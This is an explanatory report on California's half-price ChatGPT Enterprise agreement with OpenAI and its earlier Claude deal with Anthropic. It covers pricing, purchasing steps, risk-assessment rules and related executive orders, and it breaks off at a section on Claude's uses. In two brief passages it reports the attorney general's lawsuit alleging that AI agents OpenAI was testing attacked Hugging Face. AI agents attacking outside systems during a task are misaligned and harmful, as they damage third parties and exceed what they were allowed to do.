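# OpenAI's discounted ChatGPT agreement with California and the Anthropic deal before it

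## The parties and how AI subscriptions are priced

On 4 December 2026 OpenAI, which makes the AI assistant ChatGPT, announced an agreement with the State of California. Under the offer, set out in *Expanding AI access for California's public servants*, state and local agencies can use ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for organisations, with no monthly fee per user and 50% off usage. The California Department of Technology (CDT), which sets state technology policy and negotiates statewide technology contracts, finalised the deal on 1 December, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Signs Statewide Deal to Bring ChatGPT Enterprise to California's Public Servants*. In June the state had made a half-price deal with OpenAI's rival Anthropic for its assistant, Claude. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that AI agents it was testing had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts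 AI models, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California*.

### Who can buy

California's government consists of separate buyers, which CDT classifies by their relationship to the governor. In the *CDT Procurement Exchange*, its online catalogue of generative AI tools, CDT uses the term "Executive Branch State Entity" for departments, agencies, boards and commissions under the governor's direct authority, such as the Department of Motor Vehicles and Caltrans, the transportation department. The broader term "State Entity" also includes state offices outside the governor's control and public colleges and universities.

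In *Nonreporting Entities' Information Security Compliance* (2023), the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature on budgets, counted 22 state bodies outside the governor's direct authority. They include the secretary of state, the state controller, the lottery and the Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs. The Department of Justice had 5,791 positions in the 2022–23 budget, while the Little Hoover Commission, another of the 22, had seven. The count depends on one reading of the statutes, and some of the bodies the office interviewed were not sure whether they came under the governor.

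Cities, counties, special districts, public authorities and other local bodies are also buyers. Under its *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process*, CDT lets all these state and local buyers order office AI tools from contracts it has already negotiated. Only the governor's departments must first rate the risk of how they plan to use the tool.

### The governor's department and the elected attorney general

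Under Section 11545 of the Government Code, in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), the governor appoints CDT's director, subject to confirmation by the state Senate. The director serves at the governor's pleasure and reports directly to the governor on information technology. Governor Gavin Newsom appointed Christopher Given in 2026, after the previous director retired in April, Government Technology reported.

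Californians elect their attorney general separately from the governor, but at the same time and for the same term, according to Justia's *California Constitution*. The constitution makes the attorney general the state's chief law officer, with a duty to see that its laws are "uniformly and adequately enforced", subject to the governor's powers and duties. Newsom appointed the present attorney general, Rob Bonta, to fill a vacancy in April 2021. Voters elected Bonta to a full term in 2022, according to the California Budget & Policy Center's *California state constitutional offices defined*.

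California could therefore sue OpenAI in November and sign a contract with it in December without any one official having to make both decisions. The governor can replace the head of CDT at will, but not the attorney general, who is elected. CDT does not decide whom the state prosecutes or sues. Even the attorney general's own department counts as a State Entity under CDT's definition, so it appears free to order ChatGPT at the discount.

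### The assistant, the enterprise version and the API

ChatGPT and Claude are chat assistants. An employee types a request or uploads a document, and a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it) writes a reply. CDT expects government employees to use such tools for what it calls "general office productivity", which includes drafting documents, correcting grammar, summarising, scheduling, translating and organising data.

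ChatGPT Enterprise adds the features an employer needs to run the assistant for a whole workforce. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Enterprise* lists usage reports and single sign-on, which lets staff log in with their work accounts. The enterprise version also has longer context windows, so the model can take in more text at once.

OpenAI also commits not to use an Enterprise customer's business data, whether inputs or outputs, to train or improve its models, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). This matters for a county that handles residents' letters and applications, because their contents might otherwise feed into later models. The commitment does not require the text to stay on the county's own computers, and it does not address how long OpenAI keeps it.

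The API, or application programming interface, is a separate product that lets an agency's own software send text to a model and get text back. A planning department's programmers could use it to build a permit system that summarises each application as it arrives, and planners could read those summaries without opening ChatGPT. A subscription to the assistant does not necessarily include the API. OpenAI bills API use separately from ChatGPT Business, its plan for smaller teams.

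### Paying by seat and paying by usage

Software companies have long charged by the seat, which is one named user's subscription. A standard ChatGPT Business seat costs $20 a month on an annual plan, according to OpenAI. A county office that bought seats at that price for 200 employees would pay $4,000 a month. If only 50 of them used the program, the office would still pay $4,000, or $80 for each person using it.

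Under usage-based pricing, customers pay for the amount they use, as with an electricity bill. Usage is measured in tokens, which are pieces of words; a million tokens is very roughly 750,000 words of English. OpenAI's *ChatGPT rate card enterprise token based pricing* lists prices in dollars per million tokens, with separate rates for input (what the user sends), cached input (text the system has recently handled and can reuse at lower cost) and output (what the model writes). Some Enterprise customers still draw down credits under an older system. Under token-based agreements, OpenAI charges in dollars at the rates in the customer's own contract, according to its *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*.

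Suppose the same office of 200 pays an invented flat rate of $4 per million tokens. If 50 people use a million tokens each in a month, the bill is $200. If ten analysts then start feeding in entire case files and use 100 million tokens each, they add $4,000, raising the bill to $4,200 even though the number of employees with access has not changed. A 50% discount would reduce the two bills to $100 and $2,100, but the second would still be 21 times the first.

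The two pricing methods divide the risk differently. With seats, the agency loses if its staff hardly use the tool, and the company loses if they use it constantly, so sellers set limits. A ChatGPT Business seat, for example, includes a set amount of use, and customers can buy credits for more. With usage-based pricing, light use costs the agency little and brings the company little income. The agency pays for heavy use, which is hard to forecast before staff have started using the tool. OpenAI has promised governments usage estimates and spending controls that address this problem, but agencies have to set and monitor the controls themselves.

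Many enterprise contracts combine the two methods, charging a fixed platform fee per user for access and a metered fee for usage. OpenAI's standard platform fee is $15 per user per month, so the hypothetical office of 200 would pay $3,000 a month before usage charges. In September 2026 OpenAI cut the platform fee to zero for federal, state, local and tribal governments, and its California agreement also has no platform fee. An agency can therefore give every employee an account at no cost and pay only for what they use.

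### What California used before the discounts

State departments were experimenting with generative AI two years before the Anthropic deal. In May 2024 the state took on five companies to build tools with technology from firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PBS's *California to tap generative AI tools to increase services access* (2024). The tools were meant to help with problems such as traffic jams, road safety and tax guidance. The state gave itself six months to see what worked and planned to keep a person involved at every step, officials said in *California signs partnerships to utilize GenAI* (2024).

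By the following summer, departments could buy ready-made assistants. CDT's *Options for Acquiring GenAI Productivity Tools* (2025) named ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot as examples and described several ways to get such tools. A department could add them to its existing cloud computing contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Oracle. It could also look in CDT's new online marketplace of pre-approved cloud services, which still had few such tools, or sign directly with a vendor or reseller and complete the full paperwork. State departments could therefore already get ChatGPT and Claude before the 2026 agreements, which changed the price and shortened the purchasing process. Local governments were also making their own arrangements. San Francisco gave city employees Microsoft's Copilot Chat in the summer of 2025, Smart Cities Dive reported.

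In the same 2025 notice, CDT mentioned that it was exploring its own digital assistant, which became Poppy. CDT built Poppy with input from more than 20 departments, and over 2,700 employees in more than 70 departments used it during the pilot, according to the California Department of Technology's *Poppy* (2026). CDT opened it to departments statewide on 1 July 2026.

Poppy is a state-run front end that uses APIs to connect to several companies' models, including Claude. Employees open it in a web browser, pick a model, and can ask two models the same question and compare their answers. Its web search focuses on the state's ca.gov sites. CDT handles the security review and deals with suppliers so that each department does not have to.

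CDT's *Terms of Service for Poppy* (2025) bars employees from entering health records, federal tax information, criminal justice information or payment card data. CDT promises not to train models on what departments submit, and it normally keeps prompts and answers for 90 days. The terms also allow CDT or the model's supplier to retain this material to run and maintain the service. CDT can also release it in response to a valid request under the state's public records law.

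According to CDT's *Meet Poppy*, departments can pay $8 per user per month for Poppy or buy a pool of capacity for the whole department at a fixed price of between $7,500 and $50,000 per month. The smallest pool costs about as much as paying for 940 users individually. Both options have a usage threshold, above which the department pays an additional charge tied to computing costs. The bill for ChatGPT Enterprise depends almost entirely on use, while the bill for Poppy is mostly fixed, so which is cheaper for a department will depend on how much its staff use the service.

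### Timeline

- 2023: Newsom signs Executive Order N-12-23, on the responsible exploration of generative AI in state government.
- 9 May 2024: The state announces its first generative AI trials with outside companies.
- 13 June 2024: The University of California posts a systemwide agreement for ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, the version for education, in *OpenAI* (2024).
- 29 July 2025: CDT tells departments how they can buy AI assistants and says that it is exploring central contracts.
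- 6 August 2025: The General Services Administration, the federal government's central purchasing agency, offers ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per federal agency, as GSA (2025) announced.
- 20 January 2026: Proposals fall due from companies seeking CDT's statewide contracts for AI office tools, according to BidPulsar's *Invitation to Negotiate (ITN) Statewide IT Shared Services for Enterprise GenAI*.
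- 29 June 2026: The Office of the Governor of California (2026) announces the agreement with Anthropic for half-price Claude.
- 1 July 2026: Poppy becomes available to departments statewide.
- 10 September 2026: OpenAI drops its platform fee and halves usage prices for governments across the United States.
- November 2026: California's attorney general sues OpenAI.
- 1 December 2026: CDT finalises the OpenAI agreement, by Faisal's account.
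- 4 December 2026: OpenAI announces the agreement.

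## What OpenAI's agreement with California offers

The agreement sets prices and gives agencies a way to buy, but does not require them to buy anything. Faisal reports that each agency decides for itself whether to order ChatGPT Enterprise.

OpenAI had already offered the waived platform fee and half-price usage nationwide in September, as set out in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense for federal, state, local, and tribal governments* (2026), so a California county could have asked for the same discount that autumn. The December agreement adds a purchasing route, which Faisal says runs through CDT's pre-negotiated contracts for shared IT services (SITeS).

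### Which agencies and products the agreement covers

OpenAI says the offer is for "eligible" state and local agencies and mentions public servants in city halls, county offices and state agencies. If "eligible" covers the same buyers as the California Department of Technology's SITeS contracts, small special districts qualify as well as large agencies like Caltrans. The September offer included tribal governments, but OpenAI describes the California agreement as being for state and local employees, so a tribe in California may have to rely on the earlier offer.

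CDT designed the SITeS contracts for low-risk office work. A department under the governor that plans a moderate-risk or high-risk use must first send CDT a risk assessment and wait for its recommendations.

This restriction matters for the second product the agreement reportedly covers, OpenAI's API. Faisal writes that agencies can buy API access for uses such as document processing and case management, but the other published accounts of the deal describe only ChatGPT Enterprise. If the API is included, some of its likely uses are poorly suited to a contract for office tools. A program that sorts benefit applications, for example, could affect who gets help and how soon.

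It is also unclear whether the 50% discount would apply to the API. OpenAI describes the discount as applying to ChatGPT Enterprise and prices API usage separately. An agency planning to build its own software should ask for an API price in writing before budgeting for half the standard rate.

Faisal is also the only source for the completion date of 1 December. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Strikes Statewide Deal to Give California's Public Servants Access to AI Tools* (2026) supports the account of the purchasing route, reporting that agencies request a quote and submit Form 20A, and that CDT requires this form for every order under a SITeS contract.

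### The fee, the discount and the absence of a minimum

Because the platform fee is waived, a department can open accounts for its whole staff without first working out who will need one. If the usage discount applies equally to input, cached input and output, the department pays half the usual rate for each.

OpenAI asks for no minimum commitment in seats or spending, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI offers California government agencies discounted AI tools* (2026). This helps small buyers most. Faisal notes that a rural county office can start with one project without signing up its whole workforce. The term also means that OpenAI has no guaranteed income from the agreement.

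Agencies can register for a webinar on 10 December in which OpenAI will explain the offer. A budget officer will probably find the quote more useful, because an agency's rates depend on its own contract.

### Data protection

The agreement gives agencies the usual protections of ChatGPT Enterprise, which Faisal summarises as encryption, administrative oversight and a commitment not to train OpenAI's models on agency data. OpenAI describes that last protection as a "default opt-out" from training, so customers do not have to change a setting to get it. Because the opt-out is a default, a customer may be able to opt in, and an agency that wants to rule this out should check who in its organisation could make that choice.

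The administrative controls help prevent the wrong person from having an account. An agency can verify that it owns its web domain and manage all its members centrally. ChatGPT Enterprise also supports SCIM, a standard that lets an employer's staff directory create and remove accounts automatically. When an employee leaves a county government, the county's system can close their ChatGPT account along with their email account.

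These controls don't determine what an employee may paste into the assistant, and a promise not to train on a medical record does not by itself make uploading one lawful. A department that moves staff from Poppy, the state's own assistant, to ChatGPT Enterprise will need a rule equivalent to Poppy's ban on health records and other sensitive data, either in its contract or written by the department itself.

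### What a department of 1,000 users would pay

At the standard price, platform fees for 1,000 users come to $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year. The agreement reduces that to zero, but the department saves nothing on the fee compared with the offer OpenAI had made to all governments in September.

The rest of the bill depends on how much the staff use the tool. Suppose that everyone uses GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models OpenAI has listed for ChatGPT Work and for Codex, its coding agent. The model's listed rates are $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Suppose also that California's discount applies to those rates, which OpenAI has not confirmed, and that none of the input qualifies for the lower cached rate. The amounts of use below are invented.

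| Average use per employee per month | Usage per year at full rates | Total per year at standard prices, with platform fee | Total per year under the agreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Light: 100,000 tokens of input, 20,000 of output | $4,800 | $184,800 | $2,400 |
| Medium: 1 million tokens of input, 200,000 of output | $48,000 | $228,000 | $24,000 |
| Heavy: 10 million tokens of input, 2 million of output | $480,000 | $660,000 | $240,000 |

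The light user sends about 3,750 words on each of 20 working days, enough for a long memo or several letters. The medium user sends about 37,500 words a day, the length of a 125-page report. The heavy user sends ten times that, more than anyone could read in a day. An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps without waiting for instructions at each one, could use that much by working on a large set of files and rereading them as it goes.

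Nearly all of the light department's savings come from the waived fee. At standard prices, it would have paid $180,000 for access and less than $5,000 for usage. The heavy department saves more from the usage discount ($240,000 a year) than from the waiver ($180,000).

The table also shows that a halved rate does not cap spending. If staff move from medium to heavy use, the bill rises from $24,000 to $240,000 at the same discounted rates. That is more than the $228,000 the department would have paid for medium use without the discount. Because the discount halves the price of each token, doubling the number of tokens used cancels the saving.

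The number of tokens depends on how much reasoning a model does before it answers, as well as on how many questions people ask. Users can often set the amount of reasoning. OpenAI notes that more reasoning does not change the price per token but can increase the number of tokens, and so the total cost. If more reasoning doubled the output in the medium case, the discounted bill would rise from $24,000 to $36,000 for the same number of requests.

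The choice of model can matter as much as the discount. OpenAI has listed GPT-6.1 Terra at $1 for input and $5 for output, half the rates for Sol. A department that used only Terra would pay $120,000 a year for heavy use, if the work took the same number of tokens. A department that switched from Terra to Sol would cancel out the 50% discount.

Reusing text, by contrast, lowers the bill, because Sol's rate for cached input is $0.10 per million tokens, a twentieth of the ordinary input rate. If 80% of the heavy department's input qualified for the cached rate, its annual bill would fall from $240,000 to $148,800. An office that asks many questions about the same long manual might come close to that percentage, while one that handles a different file each time would not.

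A department that needs to cap its spending can calculate a usage limit per person from its budget. For example, $60,000 a year for 1,000 people is $5 per person per month, which buys 2.5 million input tokens and 500,000 output tokens at the discounted Sol rates. That is two and a half times the medium use in the table. The department would then have to enforce the limit through OpenAI's spending controls and decide what happens when a team reaches it, since cutting off a whole office in the third week of the month would make the tool hard to rely on.

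For a local comparison, Poppy costs $8 per user per month, or $96,000 a year for 1,000 users, before any extra charge for use above its threshold. Under the table's assumptions, ChatGPT Enterprise would be cheaper until average use reached four times the medium level. The usage-based price looks very good for a department whose staff mostly draft letters, but a trial with a strict limit would be a sensible first step for one that plans to use agents on its archives.

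### What OpenAI expects the tools to do

OpenAI expects public employees to spend less time on administrative tasks and more on serving California's nearly 40 million residents. It says this "could mean" faster processing of applications, easier access to information about public programmes and more responsive services. It suggests that employees could use ChatGPT to review complex documents and manage budgets. Faisal also lists drafting, data analysis and preparing briefings as intended uses.

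These are the seller's predictions about work not yet done under the agreement. OpenAI supports them with examples from Minnesota and North Carolina, where public employees already use ChatGPT for translation and for tracing unclaimed money. Whether California gets similar results will depend on what slows its agencies down. A good summary could shorten the wait if a permit sits for three weeks until someone reads it, but would make little difference if those three weeks are spent waiting for an inspector to visit the site.

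Felipe Millon, who leads OpenAI's work with state and local governments and civilian federal agencies, also predicts that the tools will "make taxpayer dollars go further", Newsroom America reports. The cost example gives a rough test of that claim. Medium use costs $24 per employee per year. If an hour of an employee's time costs the department $50 (an illustrative figure), saving each employee about half an hour a year would cover the usage charges. For heavy use, at $240 per employee, the saving would need to be just under five hours.

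That threshold is low, but the usage charge is only part of the cost. Staff need time to learn the tool and check its answers, and a single serious error in a benefits decision could cost more than a year's tokens. Saved time also does not reduce spending by itself. The department has to use it, for example to shorten queues or reduce overtime.

CDT says it has already taught generative AI skills to more than 3,600 state employees since 2024, according to Faisal, including through a six-week course for technical staff on testing and expanding such systems. A discount with no minimum could bring in many more users than that within a few months, mostly in local governments that have their own training budgets or none.

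### Terms not yet disclosed

Faisal reports that neither OpenAI nor the state has disclosed the agreement's total value or the number of employees who will use it. They may be withholding less than this suggests, because the agreement has no minimum purchase and nobody can know in advance how much agencies will order. The state could still publish an estimate or a spending limit, and later the actual orders.

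More importantly, Newsroom America, EconoTimes and Faisal all report the discount but don't say when it ends for California. OpenAI's federal agreement runs for 27 months, from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028. California's discount may cover the same period, since it builds on the same offer, but a separate state contract can have a different term.

Agencies also need to know what they will pay when the discount ends. If standard prices returned in full, the annual bill in the example would rise from $24,000 to $228,000 for medium use, and from $2,400 to $184,800 for light use. The department with the lightest use would see the largest proportional increase, because it would again be paying for access it barely needed. It could lower its bill by closing inactive accounts, but a department that had rebuilt its daily work around ChatGPT would have fewer ways to cut back.

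OpenAI has also not said which list price the 50% discount applies to. Its rates vary by model and change over time. For example, it has run a temporary promotion on GPT-5.6 Sol, guaranteed only until 21 November 2026. An agency needs to know whether its discount applies to the price on the day it signs or to whatever OpenAI charges later, and whether it applies on top of promotional prices. If the discount applies to later prices, a new model at twice the old one's list price would cost the agency as much per token as the old one did without a discount.

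The contract should settle most of these points. CDT makes each SITeS vendor's contract and a set of buyer instructions available through Cal eProcure, the state's purchasing website, and through its own procurement site. It tells agencies to review both documents before ordering. A department planning to open 1,000 accounts would want to check the clauses on the end date, the price after that date and the rates from which OpenAI calculates the discount.

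## How an agency buys AI tools through California's statewide contracts

California agencies that want new software usually have to find sellers, compare offers and negotiate terms, and a second agency that wants the same product may have to do it all again. Under the SITeS contracts, CDT negotiates with each company once, and other agencies can then order on the same terms.

### From executive order to open contracts

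In September 2023 Newsom signed Executive Order N-12-23, which directed CDT and two other state bodies to update how the state approves, buys and contracts for generative AI. CalMatters (2024) reported that guidelines issued in March 2024 required agencies to assess the risks of generative AI before using it and to name an employee to monitor it continuously. Agencies also had to send CDT any contract involving generative AI before signing it.

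By the summer of 2025 Newsom was paying more attention to speed and cost. In *Executive Order N-30-25*, signed on 15 July, he told the California Department of Technology (CDT) to look for ways to simplify IT purchases, develop shared contracts that would reduce costs, and set up a marketplace for business tools, including AI. Two weeks later CDT told departments it was working on central contracts that would let them get AI assistants "with just a purchase order".

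CDT asked companies for proposals on 12 December 2025, in invitation to negotiate number 37485. It issued six amendments in five weeks, according to the state listing reposted in BidPulsar's *Invitation to Negotiate (ITN)* (2025). The second replaced the first, and the third restored a set of requirements to their original form. CDT also moved the deadline for proposals from 20 January 2026 to 31 March.

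CDT required companies to offer discounts agreed in advance, according to its description in BidPulsar's *Statewide IT Shared Services for Enterprise GenAI Tools, Services and Productivity Solutions* (2025). Companies also had to bundle tools for business needs such as efficiency and data security, whereas a traditional contract would list separate products. Starbridge (2025), a company that tracks government tenders, adds that bidders had to meet requirements on security and data location, and show that customers had already used their products. This last requirement favours established companies over start-ups.

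Starbridge also reports that the contracts are expected to last three years, with two optional one-year extensions. If OpenAI's contract follows that pattern, agencies could order under it until December 2029, or until December 2031 if both extensions are used. California's discount could end before the contract does.

The California Department of Technology opened the contracts on 29 June 2026 with a notice to all state departments, *New Statewide IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contracts* (2026). Newsom announced the Anthropic agreement the same day, and Claude was the first AI platform in the state's shared IT services portal, according to Constantin. OpenAI followed in December. Coverage of the two deals mentions no other company with a SITeS contract for AI tools. An agency that prefers Google's Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot can check Cal eProcure for a contract and can still use the older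 routes if it finds none.

### The steps of a purchase

An agency buys ChatGPT Enterprise in four steps, drawn from the California Department of Technology's procedures for the contracts and OpenAI's announcement.

1. The agency reads the vendor's contract and the user instructions that go with it. It must also follow the state's contracting and technology manuals, which still apply to orders under a SITeS contract.
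2. It asks for a quote. The state's listing for OpenAI has the agreement and the purchasing instructions, Newsroom America reports.
3. It assesses the risk of what it plans to do with the tool. A department under the governor must do this before it buys, and may have to wait for CDT's response.
4. It completes Form 20A, whose full name is the Statewide Telecommunications/Information Technology Order Request. A state body submits the form through the intake system of CDT's procurement office. A local government sends it to CDT's contract administrator by email.

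State departments may also have to notify or bargain with a union before they introduce an AI tool. In 2025, CDT told departments that managers must work with labour relations staff to meet any such obligation. Each department's chief information officer confirms on the risk form that the labour relations officer has received and reviewed it. If a tool will change how people do their jobs, meeting these obligations could take longer than the purchase.

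The contracts save time mainly because departments can skip work they used to do themselves. In 2025, for example, a department that signed directly with an AI company had to ensure the contract included the state's cloud and AI terms. CDT says the SITeS contracts make purchases faster and cheaper, but its notices include no figures for either.

### How a department rates its risk

Departments can use one of two forms from the California Department of Technology. The full version is *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), known as SIMM 5305-F after its number in the state's information management manual. The shorter version, for simple office tasks, is SIMM 150, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment for General Office Productivity* (2025).

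On the full form, a department considers the kind of data involved, how it will use the tool, and how much harm would follow if the data were leaked or altered or the system failed. It rates the harm under FIPS 199, a federal security standard. The highest rating determines the overall risk level. In CDT's example, a system with a low FIPS rating and a moderate-risk use is high risk because it processes confidential data.

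| Risk level | Uses at this level | What a department under the governor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The tool handles no personal or confidential data. It plays no part in decisions, or an expert checks its output against the original source. | Complete either form and keep it for audits. Do not send it to CDT. Go ahead with the order. |
| Moderate | The tool handles no personal or confidential data, but its output leads to decisions in public programmes, supports other decisions without an expert's check, or involves a public-facing or mission-critical system. | Complete the full form, send it to CDT and wait for its review and recommendations. CDT may ask for a consultation. |
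| High | The tool handles personal or confidential data, or its output supports decisions that affect public safety. | Complete the full form, send it to CDT, take part in a mandatory consultation and wait for CDT's review and recommendations. |

The duties in the right-hand column apply only to bodies under the governor's direct authority. CDT encourages all other state bodies and local governments to do internal risk assessments, but does not require them to.

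The 2025 forms instead tell departments to submit the assessment to CDT at every risk level. The SITeS procedures are newer and specific to these contracts, so a department ordering under them should keep a low-risk form on file. CDT has reduced its checks on simple uses in stages since the 2024 guidelines. By October 2025, a department with a low-risk use could go ahead as soon as it had submitted the form, according to the California Department of Technology's *New SIMM 150 GenAI Risk Assessment EZ Forms* (2025). Under the SITeS procedures, CDT no longer receives that form.

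The short form is mostly a checklist. A department ticks its planned uses, such as summarising, correcting grammar or translating, and notes the safeguards it will use. It can use the form only for information that the public could obtain under the state's records law, and not for automated decision systems or anything that materially affects people's health, safety or welfare.

ChatGPT Enterprise is hard to assign to one risk level because its risk depends on how staff use it. CDT's risk scale lists chatbots as an example of moderate risk, even those that only help staff find resources, but the short form for low-risk uses has a category for conversational AI. A department that wants ChatGPT for rewording and brainstorming can cite that category.

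CDT lists code assistants as moderate risk, so a department would apparently have to send CDT the full form before letting its staff use Codex. CDT also rates "platforms used to create GenAI solutions" as moderate risk. That description fits OpenAI's API, so a department would probably need a review before using the API, even if the agreement covers it.

### Three purchases traced through the rules

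Suppose a state parks department wants 300 planners to use ChatGPT to summarise published research and non-sensitive internal reports. CDT's short form lists both tasks as examples. The department ticks "Summarization" and commits to having a qualified person check the summaries. Its chief information officer and information security officer sign the form, and the department files it. It can then submit Form 20A without waiting for CDT's opinion of the risk.

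Small changes to the plan would raise the rating. If the planners used the summaries to decide where to send survey teams, and nobody checked them against the reports, the use would be moderate risk. If some of the reports were accident records with visitors' names and injuries, the use would be high risk, no matter how carefully the planners checked the summaries.

Suppose a state benefits department wants ChatGPT to read applications for income assistance and recommend whether each applicant qualifies. CDT lists eligibility assessments for housing and income assistance as moderate risk. But the applications contain names, addresses and incomes, and personal information makes this use of ChatGPT high risk. The department must complete the full form, submit it through CDT's online ticketing system, consult CDT and wait for its recommendations.

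The full form has a second part for moderate-risk and high-risk uses, which lists 20 minimum safeguards. For example, a person must verify the output, and cloud data must stay in the United States. The department must also be able to provide the same level of service if the system fails, and it must explain how people could correct or appeal an error, such as a mistaken refusal of income assistance.

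Even after that review, the department may have the wrong contract. The SITeS contracts are for general office productivity, and the short form excludes automated decision systems from that category. Keeping a caseworker in charge would not change this, because CDT's definition includes systems whose recommendations assist a human decision as well as those that replace one. But CDT wrote steps for moderate-risk and high-risk uses into the SITeS procedures, so it seems willing to consider some of them. The department would be wise to get CDT's answer in writing before ordering.

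A county might want to do the same thing. This may be the more realistic example, since California's counties process applications for large benefit programmes such as CalFresh, which helps people buy food. The county reads the contract, gets a quote and emails Form 20A to CDT. CDT encourages the county to assess the risk, but it does not have to complete either form, consult CDT or wait for a review. If the tool wrongly marks an applicant as ineligible, they could lose the same money in either case.

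The county still has to obey privacy law and any other law that applies, and it may be breaking the contract if it uses an office tool to judge eligibility. But CDT's procedures do not require anyone outside the county to review the plan first. CDT will see the order, but it may not see how the county intends to use what it buys.

### When departments rate themselves

For the parks department, this is a sensible way to buy software. A central review of its summaries would protect very few people and would take time that CDT's staff could spend on the benefits department's plan. Small buyers, such as rural counties, also gain because they get terms that CDT negotiated for the whole state.

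The department that wants the tool also rates its risk. A low rating lets it order at once, while a higher one means a longer form and a wait of unknown length. When a case is borderline, a busy department has an obvious reason to choose "low". In the 2025 forms, CDT reserved the right to audit low ratings, but it no longer receives those forms, so it has to know which ones to ask for. It could find out from the orders, since every buyer has to submit Form 20A. CDT could pick some orders at random from departments under the governor and request the assessments behind them.

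Even an honest risk rating can go out of date. An analyst in the benefits department might start by using ChatGPT to summarise policy reports, then paste in an applicant's file during a backlog to summarise it too. A month later, the analyst is asking ChatGPT whether applicants qualify. The use has gone from low risk to high risk, but the department has made no new purchase that would prompt another assessment. OpenAI's pricing makes this more likely because there is no fee per user, so a department has little financial reason to limit who gets an account.

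CDT has several safeguards against these problems. The two officials who sign the short form certify the intended use and its risk level, so a bad rating can be traced to them. The department must update its acceptable use policy to cover generative AI. A qualified person must review what the tool produces, and staff must be able to tell which content came from AI. If the tool can search the web, the department must restrict its searches to the state's ca.gov sites. The department also needs a new assessment when it renews the product, and a new full form if it turns on AI features it did not describe the first time.

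Limiting who can use the tool is probably the most useful safeguard against drift. A department that relies on the short form must restrict the tool to groups of users who do not work with confidential or personal data. An administrator can enforce this by refusing accounts to everyone else, which is much easier than checking what people paste into a chat window. A benefits department that wanted to give its whole staff free accounts couldn't call the purchase low risk and would have to complete the full form, because its caseworkers handle personal data.

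The rule about new features would do less to stop the analyst, because the analyst used the same chat window throughout. CDT asks departments how they will check whether a system's risk level has changed, but only in the second part of the full form, which departments with low-risk uses do not complete. A department could make up for this by repeating its assessment every year and asking staff what they use the tool for.

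Counties have such safeguards only if they choose to adopt them. The short form is public, so a county without an AI policy could start by filling it in before ordering.

### What the March 2026 order requires

The rules above mostly apply to the agencies that buy AI. Vendors already have a separate form for identifying generative AI in their products, but officials told them the state would not use the form to disqualify them, Government Technology reported.

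The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 30 March, gave CDT and the Department of General Services 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that want to do business with the state. Companies would have to attest to and explain their policies on subjects including illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, harmful bias in AI models, and violations of civil rights such as unlawful surveillance.

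The same deadline applied to proposals to bar the state from contracting with companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. The attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI would not by itself meet that standard, because it is an allegation and concerns an attack by AI agents during testing.

Newsom also told the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation of a company as a supply-chain risk. If the officer considers a designation improper, CDT and the Department of General Services must issue guidance so state departments can easily keep buying from the company. This could affect Anthropic, which the Pentagon designated a supply-chain risk in 2026.

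The order itself does not impose any certification. The governor's announcement, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026), describes the order's purpose as "to explore" stronger standards for state purchases. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls the order "legally modest" because it asks for recommendations that the state may or may not put into its contracts. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) says agencies do not have to re-evaluate their existing contracts. A third law firm, Baker Botts, agrees in *California Publishes Executive Order on AI* that nobody can enforce the order on its own, but expects more to come of it because it directs state agencies to take actions that will bind companies.

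The 120 days ran out on 28 July 2026. By then the state had made progress on one part of the order, which was to help employees get access to vetted AI tools. CDT had opened the SITeS contracts and made Poppy available statewide. Not all of this progress came from the March order, because CDT had invited proposals for the contracts more than three months before Newsom signed it.

It is much harder to tell what happened to the certifications. CDT and the Department of General Services do not appear to have published their recommendations, but these may exist, since the order only required sending them to the governor. OpenAI's contract came four months after the deadline. Public accounts of the contract do not mention a certification, but an agency can check by reading it.

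Newsom has since signed another order on AI, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), in which he asked for recommendations on the state's AI safety laws. The order, signed on 18 September, mentions the March order without reporting on its progress and sets no rules for state purchases. The administration released the recommendations two months later in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They include independent safety testing for AI companies and state power to order an emergency shutdown. If they became law, they would apply to AI companies whether or not those companies sold anything to the state.

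The September order could still help agencies choose a product. It gave the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to set the criteria for independent organisations that will check AI models for safety risks. Once those organisations start work, a department comparing ChatGPT with Claude could ask each company for an outside assessment as well as its own assurances.

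## Anthropic's half-price Claude agreement with California

State and local agencies could order Claude under the SITeS contracts five months before they could order ChatGPT. Newsom announced the agreement with Anthropic on 29 June 2026, the day CDT opened the contracts, and Claude was the first AI tool available under them. State agencies can get it at "a 50% discounted price per seat", according to *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (California Governor's Office, 2026). Cities and counties get the same offer. Anthropic also provides free training and technical help.

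Some departments were already using Claude, and CDT wanted them to move to the new contract. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives California Government a Discount on Claude* reports that CDT's director, Chris Given, told Politico that "a lot of departments" would switch. He argued that the state should negotiate the best possible price for a tool its staff are going to use more. The California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) quotes Tiffany Angulo, who runs statewide technology purchasing at CDT, as saying that a single agreement saves departments from "navigating a lengthy procurement process".

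Neither announcement gives an end date, a minimum order or an estimate of how many seats agencies will buy. Maryland announced a similar deal with Anthropic the year before, according to StateScoop's *California agencies get access to Anthropic's AI tools at half price*, although the governor's office calls California's partnership the first of its kind. California's agreement may still be the first to combine a statewide discount with the same price for local governments.

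### What the state uses Claude for

The governor's office named several uses that had begun before the agreement:

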